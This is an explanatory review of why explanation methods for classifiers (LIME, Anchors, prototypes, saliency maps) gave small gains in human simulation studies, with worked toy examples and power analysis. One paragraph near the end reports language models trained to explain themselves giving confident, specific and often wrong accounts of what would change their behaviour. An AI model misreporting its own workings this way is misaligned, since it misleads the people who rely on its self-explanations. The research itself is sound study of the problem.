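# Why algorithmic explanations gave small gains in human simulation of classifiers

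## Simulation tests and the explanations they compare

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as positive and negative film reviews. Many classifiers today are neural networks, which compute their outputs in so many small numerical steps that nobody can read the reasons from the program. Researchers have therefore written algorithms that probe a trained classifier and explain its outputs with, for example, a list of weighted words, a rule, a similar case or a heat map over an image. Simulation studies test these explanations by asking people to predict the classifier's output with and without them, then comparing how often the predictions are right. The difference has usually been small. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) compared five kinds of explanation on film reviews and income records and found a clear improvement in very few cases.

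Take a five-word review, "This movie is not bad", which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin use in *Anchors* (2018). Suppose a classifier computes the probability that a review is positive, and outputs "positive" when that probability is above 0.5. In a real classifier every word may matter. In this toy one only "not" and "bad" do, and the numbers are invented:

| Words in the review | Probability of positive | Output |
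|---|---|---|
| "not" and "bad" | 0.90 | positive |
| "not" only | 0.30 | negative |
| "bad" only | 0.15 | negative |
| neither | 0.45 | negative |

A simulation test measures whether a person can predict the classifier's output. Almost anyone would predict positive for both "This movie is not bad" and "This movie is not dull", but they would be wrong about the second, because the classifier outputs 0.30 when a review contains "not" without "bad". A good explanation should help people predict the output for the second review.

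### Two tasks and one measure

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed two simulation tests with people. In forward simulation, participants receive an input and an explanation and must give the classifier's output, "regardless of the true output". For example, if the classifier labels the review "This movie is not bad" positive, the right answer is "positive", even though the true label may be negative if the critic gave the film one star.

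The second task is counterfactual simulation. In the original definition, participants receive an input, its output and an explanation, and say what would have to change for the classifier to output something else. For the toy classifier, "replace *not* with *so*" would be a correct answer. Because collecting people's own edits scales badly, Hase and Bansal had the experimenter edit the input and the participant predict the new output. For example, participants told that "This movie is not bad" came out positive would predict the output for "This movie is not dull". *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) keeps the original definition. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), which compares explanations of large language models, uses the newer one, as does most of the evidence.

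The two tasks also differ in when participants see explanations. In Hase and Bansal's forward test, participants studied a batch of explained examples and then predicted outputs on other reviews without explanations, so that the explanations could not give the answer away. In their counterfactual test, participants could see an explanation while predicting, but it was for the original review, not the edited one.

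Both tasks yield the same measure:

simulation accuracy = inputs on which the person's answer matches the classifier's output ÷ all inputs tested

gain = 100 × (simulation accuracy with explanations − simulation accuracy without)

If participants correctly predict the classifier's output on 62 of 100 reviews without explanations and on 66 with them, the gain is 4 percentage points. The two conditions must differ only in the explanations, with the same examples and outputs in both, because people learn something from the outputs alone.

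### Explanations from altered copies: LIME and Anchors

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, needs no access to the inside of a classifier. It only has to run it. The algorithm makes many altered copies of the input, records the classifier's output on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results. For text the alteration is deletion. Lopardo and Garreau (2022), in *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, describe the usual procedure: a thousand copies, each with a random number of distinct words removed, and every occurrence of a removed word gone. Copies closer to the original count for more. The fitted model g minimises

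Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

where f(z) is the classifier's probability on copy z and π(z) is the weight for closeness. A cap on the number of words in g keeps the result readable.

On the toy classifier the copies of "This movie is not bad" fall into the four rows of the table. Let the four cases come up equally often, and let a copy's weight halve for each of the two relevant words it lacks, so that the weights are 1, ½, ½ and ¼. The best-fitting linear model is then

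g = 0.05 + 0.45 (if "not" is present) + 0.30 (if "bad" is present).

The participant sees "not +0.45, bad +0.30", together with the baseline of 0.05 and the total of 0.80. Hase and Bansal showed five words in this format, along with the classifier's predicted output. The positive weight on "bad" looks odd but is right for this review, because deleting the word lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.30. It would be wrong for "This movie is bad", where the word lowers the probability. A reader who has seen "not" carry positive weight in one sentence may expect it to do so in the next, and the explanation doesn't show which other sentences the weight applies to. LIME's inventors raised this concern two years after introducing the method.

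Ribeiro and colleagues responded with Anchors. An anchor is a rule of the form "if these words are present, the output will almost always stay the same." Its precision is how often the classifier gives the original output on altered copies that satisfy the rule, and Ribeiro and colleagues required at least 0.95. Its coverage is the share of all altered copies to which the rule applies. The search starts from an empty rule, keeps adding whichever word raises the estimated precision most, and stops once the precision clears the threshold with high confidence.

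Suppose each word of the review is kept in a copy with probability one half. The empty rule has precision 0.25, since only copies with both "not" and "bad" are classified as positive. Adding either word raises precision to 0.5, and adding both raises it to 1, which ends the search. The participant reads that the output is positive if the review contains "not" and "bad". This rule covers a quarter of the copies and gives no guidance for a review like "This movie is not dull".

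An anchor is a sufficient condition for an output, whereas LIME divides influence among the words, so the two can explain the same output differently. Lopardo and Garreau built a classifier that outputs positive when a review contains "not" and "bad", or contains "good", and explained a review with all three words. LIME gave "good" the largest weight and "not" and "bad" equal smaller ones. Anchors returned "good" alone, because it is the shorter of the two sufficient rules. Lopardo and Garreau also tested a classifier that requires both "very" and "good". The anchor included "very" when the word occurred four times in the review but not when it occurred five times, because the sampling treats each occurrence separately. A sampled copy of the review keeps at least one of four occurrences with probability 15/16, or 0.94, just under the precision threshold, and at least one of five with probability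 31/32, or 0.97, just over it.

### Similar cases and paths across the boundary

A prototype explanation explains a label by pointing to a known case. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built an image classifier that does this. During training it learns a set of typical parts for each class, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow, and ties each one to a patch of a training image. For a new photograph it scores how strongly each part is present and takes a weighted sum of the scores. In their example, a clay-coloured sparrow's head scored 3.954 against the prototype for its own species and 1.447 against that of a Brewer's sparrow. Chen, Li and colleagues contrast this method with explanations fitted to a finished network, because its comparisons with prototypes determine the class.

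Hase and Bansal extended the idea to text and tables. Their network turns each review into a vector (a list of numbers). The score of a class is the similarity between that vector and the nearest prototype of the class, calculated as e^(−d²) for a distance d. If "This movie is not bad" lies at a squared distance of 0.2 from the closest positive prototype and 1.5 from the closest negative one, the scores are 0.82 and 0.22 and the output is positive. Participants saw the score, the most similar training review and up to six words that contributed most to the similarity. For the test review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", the similar review was "Murders by Numbers isn't a great movie, but it's a perfectly acceptable widget", and participants had to work out what the two had in common.

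Decision boundary paths address the opposite question of what would make the output flip. The decision boundary separates inputs that get one output from inputs that get the other. In *xGEMs*, Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2018) used a generative model, a network that produces realistic images from a compact code. They adjusted an image's code step by step, keeping the picture close to the original, until the classifier's label switched. When they applied this to a hair-colour classifier trained only on black-haired men and blond women, some faces changed gender on the way from one hair colour to the other.

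For text, Hase and Bansal sampled 10,000 altered copies of a review, kept those with the opposite output, and chose the one with the fewest changed words. They then ordered the edits so that each step changed the evidence margin, the positive score minus the negative score, as little as possible. In the toy case one edit is enough:

- "This movie is not bad", margin +0.80
- "This movie is so bad", margin −0.70

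Participants saw each step with its margin, or the last four steps if the path was longer.

### Gradients and coefficients

Except for prototypes, the methods so far change the input and look at the output. Saliency maps instead use the classifier's internal arithmetic. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts with an image classifier whose score for "dog" is a weighted sum of pixel values, so the size of each weight measures that pixel's importance. Near any given image, a weighted sum also approximates a deep network's score. The weights of that sum are the gradient, or the rate at which the score changes as each pixel changes, and one backward pass through the network computes them all. The map shows each pixel's largest absolute gradient across the colour channels, so bright patches mark where a small change would move the score most. For text,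 the same calculation runs on the numbers that represent each word, and the result appears as highlighting.

Gradients have a blind spot, for which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example. Let a function rise from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and stay flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a saliency map would give x no importance, although x is the only reason the output is 1 and not 0. Their remedy, integrated gradients, picks a neutral baseline (a black image, or zeros in place of the word vectors), moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, and averages the gradient along the way:

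score of feature i = (xᵢ − baselineᵢ) × average gradient for i along the path

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average gradient is ½ and the score is ½ × 2 = 1. The scores always add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. If a differentiable classifier gave "This movie is not bad" 0.90 and the baseline, an empty review, 0.45, the scores of the five words would add up to 0.45.

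LIME, saliency maps and integrated gradients are feature attributions, explanations that score each part of the input for its effect on the output. The coefficients of a linear model are also feature attributions, but they don't need to be estimated because they define the classifier. Suppose a linear classifier scores a review containing "not bad" by starting at 0.2, then subtracting 0.5 for "not" and 1.6 for "bad". The total is −1.9, which the logistic function converts to a 0.13 probability that the review is positive, so the classifier labels it negative. This is wrong because the classifier scores each word separately and cannot represent "not bad", but a participant with the coefficients could predict the mistake by adding three numbers. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, highlighted words by their coefficients in a linear classifier that separates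 genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. They also trained a second linear model to imitate BERT, a neural language model they had adapted to the same task, and explained BERT with the second model's coefficients and most heavily weighted words.

### Local, global, faithful

Nearly all of these explanations are local, meaning that each concerns the output on one input. Coefficients are global, because "bad" has a weight of −1.6 in every review the linear classifier processes. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that local explanations help justify a particular decision, such as a loan refusal, while global ones help with scientific understanding or finding bias. A forward simulation test falls awkwardly between the two, because it usually gives people local explanations of some inputs and asks them to predict the outputs on others.

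Faithfulness, which some papers call correctness or fidelity, is how accurately an explanation describes what drives the classifier's output. A local explanation can be partly faithful, and its accuracy depends on how far an input is from the one it explains. The LIME model above is within 0.10 of the toy classifier's output on the original review but is off by 0.40 on a review with neither word. Ribeiro and colleagues required accuracy only near the input being explained, and noted that features that matter globally may not matter near a given input, and vice versa. A linear classifier's coefficients describe it exactly, but the coefficients of a model that imitates BERT are faithful to BERT only to the extent that the imitation is good.

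An explanation is plausible if it agrees with the reasons a person would give, which is separate from whether it is faithful. Arora and colleagues point out that checking explanations against reasons collected from experts measures only plausibility. For "This movie is not bad", most readers would find a negative value on "bad" more sensible than +0.30, but the negative value would be less faithful to the toy classifier.

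### Prediction as a stand-in for understanding

In 2017 the field had no shared test of whether an explanation worked. Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that researchers would declare some family of models interpretable, on a standard of "you'll know it when you see it", and then optimise within it. That left no way to compare a linear model using few words with a prototype model using few cases. Simulation tests allow the comparison because they ask people to predict the classifier's output, whatever form the explanation takes. A prediction is correct if it matches that output, even when the classifier is wrong. The test doesn't require doctors or loan officers, so researchers can run it with many ordinary participants.

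Another argument for simulation tests rests on the meaning of "understand". Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that we can hardly say people understand a model if they are confident of what it will do and often wrong. This seems right, but it doesn't imply that people who predict a model correctly understand it. Hase and Bansal go further and treat successful prediction as a sign that a person understands why the classifier produces its outputs. That inference is weaker, because someone who ignores the classifier and judges the reviews themselves will match an accurate classifier most of the time. Hase and Bansal therefore chose test items so that guessing the true label would not help.

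A small gain is also ambiguous by itself, because the explanation may be wrong, or it may be correct but people could not use it. Arora and colleagues argue that simulating a classifier after a handful of examples is hard, and that people may learn a few correct associations without knowing how they combine. For example, a participant may correctly learn that "bad" without "not" means a low probability in the toy classifier, and still mispredict its output for "This movie is not dull". Arora and colleagues therefore also asked participants to edit reviews to lower the classifier's confidence, and measured how much it fell. *Towards a Unified Framework* adds, with caveats, that simulation tests bear on both the faithfulness of an explanation and its intelligibility.

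Simulation is also a simplified task, and Doshi-Velez and Kim left open which features a simplified task must share with the real one for its results to carry over. They list time pressure and expertise among the likely ones. In the slides for their paper, Hase and Bansal give other meanings of explanation quality, including building trust and checking that a model is fair. An explanation can be useful in these ways even if it doesn't help people predict the model's output. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, and the most influential words included "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. An engineer who reads that list knows that she shouldn't trust the 94% and should remove the headers, even if the explanation didn't improve her simulation accuracy.

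## How small the gains were

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates in person. Every student had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, because the explanations involve conditional probabilities and approximations. Hase and Bansal randomly assigned each student to one of ten conditions, which paired five explanation methods with two kinds of data, film reviews and income records. The methods were LIME, Anchors, prototypes, decision boundary paths, and Composite, which showed the other four explanations together but cut the decision boundary path down to the set of edits that flips the output.

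They excluded two students who scored low on a check of their understanding of the explanation method and the test, and one who finished implausibly fast. Ten students came back for a second test with a different dataset and method. Once every condition had at least three complete tests, they assigned any remaining students to Composite. In total there were 39 tests and 2,166 predictions, so the results for most conditions come from three or four people.

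### Two rounds on the same items

The film-review classifier was a neural network that classified single sentences. Its data came from a set of 10,662 excerpts, and it was right on 81% of those that Hase and Bansal held back from training. The income classifier used the Adult dataset, a standard table of personal records with columns such as age and education, to predict whether each of 15,682 people earned more than $50,000 a year. It was right on 83% of the held-back records.

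The forward simulation test had four phases:

1. Students studied 16 inputs with their true labels and the classifier's outputs, but no explanations.
2. They predicted the classifier's output on 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back at the examples.
3. They studied the same 16 examples again, now with explanations.
4. They predicted the outputs on the same new inputs a second time.

In the counterfactual simulation test, which had no study phases, students saw 16 or 32 inputs, each with its true label, the classifier's output and an edited version. They predicted the classifier's output on each edited version, then repeated the task on the same items with an explanation of the output on each original input.

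Hase and Bansal chose inputs for the forward test so that the classifier was right on half of them and wrong on the other half, and they split each half evenly between positive and negative outputs. Someone who ignored the classifier and always gave the true label would score 50%. In the counterfactual test, each edit had an even chance of leaving the output unchanged, so repeating the original output would also score 50%. Students had to answer every item, which matters most for Anchors because a rule that covers few inputs can look very good if people only answer where it applies.

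Hase and Bansal attribute any gain between the first and second rounds to the explanations alone, since nothing else changed. But no group of students did both rounds without explanations. Improvement from practice, or from a second look at the 16 examples, would raise the measured gain, and fatigue would lower it. If practice had a larger effect than fatigue, the explanations helped even less than the figures below suggest.

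Hase and Bansal did check whether bad luck in the first round had inflated the gains, since students who do badly by chance tend to do better in the second round, whatever happens in between. The largest gains came from conditions whose first-round accuracy was above average or, in one case, within 1.15 points of the average, so this kind of luck doesn't explain them. Hase and Bansal also estimated each method's first-round accuracy with a statistical model that pulls unusually low averages towards the overall average.

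### Gains by data and by test

Without explanations, students correctly predicted the classifier's output on 62.67% of the film reviews and 70.74% of the income records. Flipping a coin would give 50%, so they had apparently learned something from the examples and outputs, or guessed well. Their accuracy could still have risen by 37 points on reviews and 29 on records.

| Method | Gain, film reviews | p | Gain, income records | p |
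|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 ± 9.58 | .834 | **+11.25 ± 8.83** | .014 |
| Anchors | +1.71 ± 9.43 | .704 | +5.01 ± 8.58 | .234 |
| Prototypes | +3.68 ± 9.67 | .421 | +1.68 ± 10.07 | .711 |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 ± 13.25 | .756 | +5.27 ± 10.08 | .271 |
| Composite | +3.80 ± 11.09 | .486 | +0.33 ± 10.30 | .952 |

The number after ± gives the 95% confidence interval. Hase and Bansal calculated it by repeatedly resampling students and items from their data and measuring how much the gain varied. The p-value is the probability of a gain at least this far from zero if the explanations had no effect.

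They then regrouped the same 2,166 predictions by test. Accuracy without explanations was 69.71% in the forward test and 63.13% in the counterfactual test.

| Method | Gain, forward | p | Gain, counterfactual | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +5.70 ± 9.05 | .197 | +5.25 ± 10.59 | .309 |
| Anchors | +0.86 ± 10.48 | .869 | +5.66 ± 7.91 | .140 |
| Prototypes | −2.64 ± 9.59 | .566 | **+9.53 ± 8.55** | .032 |
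| Decision boundary | −0.92 ± 11.87 | .876 | +2.48 ± 11.62 | .667 |
| Composite | −2.07 ± 8.51 | .618 | +7.36 ± 9.38 | .122 |

Only two of the twenty gains are statistically significant at the 5% level, before correcting for multiple tests. LIME raised accuracy on income records by 11.25 points, and prototypes raised accuracy in the counterfactual test by 9.53 points. Both estimates are imprecise, with intervals of about 2 to 20 points for LIME and 1 to 18 for prototypes. Four of the other eighteen estimates are negative.

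The two tables divide the same predictions in different ways, so the LIME figure combines forward and counterfactual tests, and the prototype figure combines reviews and records. Neither table shows how much LIME helped with forward simulation of the income classifier. Hase and Bansal do conclude that LIME helped in both tests on income records, and that prototypes did well in the counterfactual test on both kinds of data.

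Simple averages make the overall size easier to see. The following figures are arithmetic on the two tables, with each method counting equally, and Hase and Bansal don't report them:

| Slice of the data | Mean gain of the five methods | Extra correct answers on a 32-item test |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 1.7 points | 0.5 |
| Income records | 4.7 points | 1.5 |
| Forward simulation | 0.2 points | 0.1 |
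| Counterfactual simulation | 6.1 points | 1.9 |

If every prediction counts equally instead, the mean gain over the whole study is about 3 points, or one more correct answer on a 32-item test. The difference between the forward and counterfactual averages is large relative to the averages themselves. Hase and Bansal cautiously suggest that prototypes may help only when students see them alongside the inputs, which happens only in the counterfactual test. In the forward test, students had to remember what they had learned from 16 explained examples, which some reported was difficult. The gap between reviews and records is smaller and, given the wide intervals, may not be real.

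Hase and Bansal expected the four methods to complement each other, since each gives a different kind of information. But none of the four gains in the tables for Composite, which combined the methods, is distinguishable from zero, even though students made more predictions in this condition (574) than in any other. On income records, LIME alone gave the largest gain in the study, while LIME together with the three other explanations gave a gain of a third of a point. There is no sign that the benefits added up. The results also don't establish that the extra explanations cancelled out LIME's benefit, because the two conditions had different students and their intervals overlap.

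The inventors of LIME and Anchors each proposed a way to select a small set of examples that together cover as many inputs as possible. Hase and Bansal accept that the two methods might have done better in the forward test with these procedures. They left the procedures out because prototypes and decision boundary paths have no equivalent, and because it wasn't clear that they would be useful for text.

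### Students' ratings and students' accuracy

Whenever students saw an explanation they also rated it from 1 to 7, in answer to the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" Hase and Bansal told them to judge how well the explanation showed the reasons for the output, even when the output was wrong. The mean ratings were:

| Method | Film reviews | Income records |
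|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4.78 | 5.36 |
| Anchors | 3.86 | 4.99 |
| Prototypes | 4.45 | 4.20 |
| Decision boundary | 3.85 | 4.61 |
| Composite | 4.47 | 5.10 |

On income records, LIME has the highest rating and the largest gain, while Composite has the second-highest rating and the smallest gain. Prototypes, the only method with a clear gain in the counterfactual test, have the lowest rating on income records.

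Hase and Bansal tested the link between ratings and usefulness more directly in the second round of the counterfactual test, where a student rates an explanation and predicts the output on the edited input at the same time. If ratings were a good guide to usefulness, students would be right more often on the items whose explanations they rated highly. A rating of 5 instead of 4 went with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points for the 640 responses on film reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 for the 515 responses on income records. Because some people give high ratings to everything, Hase and Bansal also rescaled each student's ratings to that student's own average and spread. On film reviews, a rating one standard deviation above the student's average then went with a change of between −3.9 and +12.2 points.

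All of these intervals include zero, and all leave room for a modest positive relationship, particularly the last. Hase and Bansal found that high ratings are poor evidence of a gain, but they point out that they haven't shown ratings and accuracy to be unrelated. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later study with more participants, supports this. In it, 200 people predicted the labels that a simulated AI gave to time series, using heat maps that were correct to varying degrees. People's ratings correlated with their simulation accuracy only when the heat maps were fully correct. Outside an experiment, users rarely know whether a heat map is fully correct.

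### What reviews of user studies count

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviews 97 papers that evaluated an explainable model or explanation technique with human participants. The papers come from five years of nine conferences on human-computer interaction and machine learning, and the review groups their results by what the researchers measured. It describes the effect of explanations on objective understanding as mixed, but this category includes tasks such as predicting which features matter to the model, as well as forward simulation.

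In their table of results, eleven papers compare objective understanding with and without explanations. Four report only positive effects, four report positive effects in some conditions but not others, and three report no effect or a negative one.

The count overstates the benefit of explanations in some places. Two of the four papers with only positive effects are there because people understood a white-box model better, meaning a model simple enough for people to follow its calculations. This is different from adding explanations to an unchanged classifier. The other two found purely positive results from explanations themselves. Alqaraawi and colleagues tested saliency maps, and Wang and Yin tested counterfactual explanations and feature importance. Arora and colleagues appear among the positive results because their explanations of a linear classifier helped people edit reviews to lower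 its confidence, even though the same explanations didn't help people predict its outputs. On the other hand, Rong and colleagues describe LIME on tabular data as the only success in Hase and Bansal's study, and leave out the gain from prototypes in the counterfactual test.

A newer review, Müller's *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (2024), covers only images. It collects 68 user studies of saliency maps from 52 publications. Each study had to use a real neural network for image classification or a related task, explain it with a real attribution method, and measure how well people performed a task, not just whether they trusted or liked the explanations. Müller set no minimum for sample size or statistical analysis, and only 53% of the studies report any statistical test of human performance, so some of the benefits she counts may be due to chance.

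Of the 68 studies, 47 compared saliency maps with no explanation. Saliency maps helped in 26 of those (55.3%), made no difference in 33 (70.2%) and did harm in 14 (29.8%). The percentages add up to more than 100 because a study that found a benefit in one condition and none in another counts under both headings. Müller warns against reading much into these percentages because they show only that an effect occurred somewhere in a study, not how large or consistent it was.

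Among the studies she reviewed that asked people to predict the AI's output, none found consistent benefits. Two found that saliency maps didn't help, one of them a 2018 study of visual question answering. Shen and Huang found that the maps made people's predictions worse. In several others, whether the maps helped depended on the explanation method, on whether the AI was right, or on what the task required. Colin and colleagues, for example, asked people to predict a classifier's output on three sets of images. Saliency maps helped when the classifier relied on a bias in the images and when it correctly distinguished similar leaves, but not when it kept confusing two similar classes.

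Reinhard, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction*, reviewed 107 experiments from a search that ran to May 2025. Their analysis is qualitative. It maps how explanations affect users' perceptions, behaviour and results at work, but does not estimate the size of the gain.

There is also a larger literature on decisions made with AI support, where people see the AI's output and have to get the answer right themselves. Müller describes two reviews of it, by Fok and Weld and by Schemmer and colleagues, which both concluded that explanations did not improve performance. Schemmer and colleagues found that people with an explained AI did better than people working alone, but no better than people who saw the AI's outputs without explanations. Neither review can substitute for simulation results, because a person can make good decisions by following an accurate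 AI without being able to predict its outputs.

Some studies compare several explanation methods with each other but include no condition without explanations. Rong and colleagues warn that such a comparison always produces a winner but doesn't show whether the winner was useful. These results can't be compared with Hase and Bansal's gains.

### The same result elsewhere

Arora and colleagues found no evidence that explanations improved simulation accuracy, which stayed slightly above random guessing. They consider this a stronger negative result than earlier ones because their participants could edit the training examples and watch the outputs and explanations change, and because the explanations did not help even with a linear classifier, a type researchers usually regard as interpretable on its own.

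In another study that Rong and colleagues review, Sixt and colleagues compared counterfactual and concept-based explanations of an image classifier with example images from each class. None of the explanations was better than the examples. Baer and colleagues had no condition without explanations, so their experiment can't show how much the explanations helped. But even when the heat maps marked exactly the part of the time series that determined the label, only some participants predicted the labels well above chance. Some of those who predicted well described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used.

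Researchers now run similar tests with LLM simulators, large language models that predict the output in place of a human. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) applies counterfactual simulation to two language models that explained their own behaviour on open-ended prompts. Five LLM simulators, from a small open model to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, predicted what each model would do on changed versions of the prompts, with the explanation or with only the transcript. The explanations did not improve the predictions for either model. The researchers then trained the models to explain themselves better. The new explanations helped the weaker simulators and hurt the stronger ones, because they contained confident, specific and often wrong claims about what would change the model's behaviour.

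## Whether the test could detect a gain

A small gain may be due to the test rather than the explanations. A study can miss a real gain if it has too few participants, asks them to remember too much, or scores their answers too coarsely. Careless designs can overstate the gain by letting people score well without learning anything about the classifier, which makes the results of careful studies look disappointing by comparison.

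### The smallest gain a study can find

The 95% intervals in Hase and Bansal's study range from ±8 to ±13 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, so an interval of ±9 points, near the narrow end, has a standard error of 9 ÷ 1.96 = 4.6 points. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true gain. With that interval, an estimate is significant at the 5% level only if it is more than 9 points from zero.

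*Statistical Reliability of 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies (Extended Version)* (2020) defines statistical power as the probability that a test correctly rejects the hypothesis of no effect when that hypothesis is false. Researchers usually aim for 80%. If the true gain is G, estimates from repeated studies would scatter around G, and 80% of them would be above G − 0.84 × 4.6. For 80% power this point must be at 9 points, so

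G = 9 + 0.84 × 4.6 ≈ 13 points

The same reasoning gives the chance of finding smaller gains, and the amount of data that would raise that chance to 80%:

| True gain | Chance of a significant result with ±9 | Data needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 10% | 18 times as much |
| 5 points | 19% | 6.6 times as much |
| 10 points | 59% | 1.7 times as much |
| 13 points | 81% | the same amount |

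Hase and Bansal ran 39 tests and would have needed about 260 to detect a 5-point gain 80% of the time. That requires a 95% confidence interval of ±3.5 points, because 3.5 + 0.84 × (3.5 ÷ 1.96) = 5. Their interval was ±9, and an interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data, so narrowing it to ±3.5 takes (9 ÷ 3.5)² = 6.6 times the data.

The extra data must also include new inputs. Hase and Bansal showed all their students the same items within each kind of data. This removes differences between conditions that come from the items, but as they point out, each additional test adds less information. With seven times as many students on the same 32 reviews, the estimate would still depend on which reviews were chosen.

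For a new study there is a rough planning formula. If people are right about 65% of the time, and one group sees explanations while another doesn't, each group needs

2 × 0.65 × 0.35 × (2.8 ÷ G)² predictions

where G is the gain as a fraction and 2.8 is 1.96 + 0.84. A gain of 13 points needs about 210 predictions per group, and a gain of 5 points about 1,430. Both numbers are too low in practice, because predictions by the same person, or on the same input, are not independent.

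The G in these calculations should be the smallest gain that would matter, chosen in advance. *Statistical Reliability* warns against computing power afterwards from the observed effect, because the result adds nothing to the p-value and the interval and tends to be too high, especially in small studies with erratic estimates. A non-significant gain also doesn't rule out a real one. Anchors raised accuracy on film reviews by 1.7 points, with an interval from −7.7 to +11.1, so the explanations may have done harm, or helped about as much as LIME seemed to on income records. Hase and Bansal say that other methods may improve simulation accuracy and that they have not estimated this precisely.

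Low power also inflates the significant results. If a method's true gain is 5 points and the interval is ±9, an estimate is significant only when chance raises it above 9 points, and the estimates that pass average 11.5 points. Either of Hase and Bansal's two significant gains could come from a method that really adds 5 points, so a repeat of the experiment might well find a gain half as large.

The study measures the average gain across its conditions more precisely than the gain in any one of them. The gains for the ten pairs of method and data average 3.2 points. If the ten estimates were independent, the interval around that average would be about ±3.2 points, so the average gain probably lies between 0 and about 6 points. The true interval is somewhat wider because the conditions shared items and ten students took part twice. Hase and Bansal's experiment was therefore too small to rank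 five methods, but it is evidence against the idea that explanations of these kinds typically add 10 points.

Small samples are common in research on language. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) simulated studies in which people rate the output of language systems. With the variance typical of most of the datasets, the most common design at a major 2019 conference, three workers rating 100 items, was underpowered for effects smaller than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even with low variance, detecting an effect of 0.05 took at least ten ratings for each of 100 items. Rating output is a different task from predicting a classifier's output, but a difference of 0.05, or 5 percentage points, is similarly hard to detect in both.

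### Two significant results in twenty tests

Hase and Bansal tested each of the twenty gains separately at the 5% level, ten in each of two tables. If no explanation had any effect, ten independent tests would still produce at least one p-value below .05 in 40% of studies, since 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40. Each table contains exactly one such p-value. Both tables use the same predictions, so lucky answers from a few students can raise a gain in each.

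The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests:

| Result | p | Corrected for 10 tests | Corrected for 20 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, income records | .014 | .14 | .28 |
| Prototypes, counterfactual test | .032 | .32 | .64 |

Neither result is significant under Bonferroni's method, or under a less strict one that limits the expected share of false findings among the results a study reports. With ten tests, the less strict method requires the smallest p-value to be below .005, or the second smallest below .010, and so on up to .05 for the largest. No p-value in either table meets its limit.

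Correcting for ten tests makes false alarms rarer but missed gains more common. With a limit of .005 per test and the same ±9 interval, a method needs a true gain of about 17 points to be detected 80% of the time, up from 13 without the correction. Someone with a good prior reason to expect LIME to help on tables could also argue that only that test matters, so its p-value of .014 needs no correction. Repeating that single condition with enough participants and no other tests would resolve the problem. Until then, LIME's gain on tables is promising but unconfirmed.

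### Explanations that give the answer away

Leakage occurs when an explanation reveals the output that the participant has to predict. For example, the toy classifier's LIME explanation of "This movie is not bad" includes the total, 0.80. A participant who sees this total only has to notice that it is above 0.5. She can predict the output correctly every time this way without learning anything about how the classifier would label "This movie is not dull." Hase and Bansal list three studies from 2018 and 2019 in which participants saw explanations of the same items whose outputs they had to predict.

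How much an explanation leaks about a model's output depends on its format. A list of words with signs and a total gives the output directly, while a saliency map over a photograph only shows where a network was sensitive, so the viewer still has to guess the answer. According to Arora and colleagues, Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested saliency maps for a system that answers questions about images, and the maps didn't help people predict its answers even when shown during the test.

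A newer experiment has several of these problems at once. Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour (2023), in *Proto-lm*, built prototypes into a large language model and used the five training texts most similar to an input as the explanation. They asked three crowd workers to replicate the model's decisions on 50 film-review sentences and 50 items from a question-answering dataset. Workers replicated this share of the decisions on film reviews:

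| Explanation | Decisions replicated |
|---|---|
| Random prototypes | 42.3% |
| Guided backpropagation (a gradient method) | 78.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 84.7% |
| LIME | 87.3% |
| Most similar prototypes | 90.0% |

These figures are far higher than any in Hase and Bansal's study, where students averaged 63% on film reviews before they saw explanations. But the sample questionnaire that Xie and colleagues published shows the sentiment of each similar review below its text, so a worker can answer by counting labels. For the review "could easily be called the best korean film of 2002", all five similar reviews are positive, and so is the model's decision.

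The workers also had little need for an explanation. Xie and colleagues used their most accurate models because earlier work had found that prototypes are more useful when the model is accurate. The best one classified 97% of film reviews correctly, so it would make one or two mistakes in 50 reviews. Anyone who reads English can replicate most of its decisions by judging the review. The questionnaire for LIME and the gradient methods in fact showed workers a review with words highlighted in green and red and asked for the review's sentiment, not the model's decision.

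The random prototypes are a poor baseline. Workers who saw them scored 42.3%, worse than guessing, although they could have read the reviews. A sample questionnaire with random prototypes falsely states that the model matched the review with these examples because it considered them similar, and workers probably trusted the labels underneath. Much of the 48-point difference between random and real prototypes may therefore come from the random ones misleading workers. LIME scored 2.7 points below the real prototypes, a difference of four answers out of 150.

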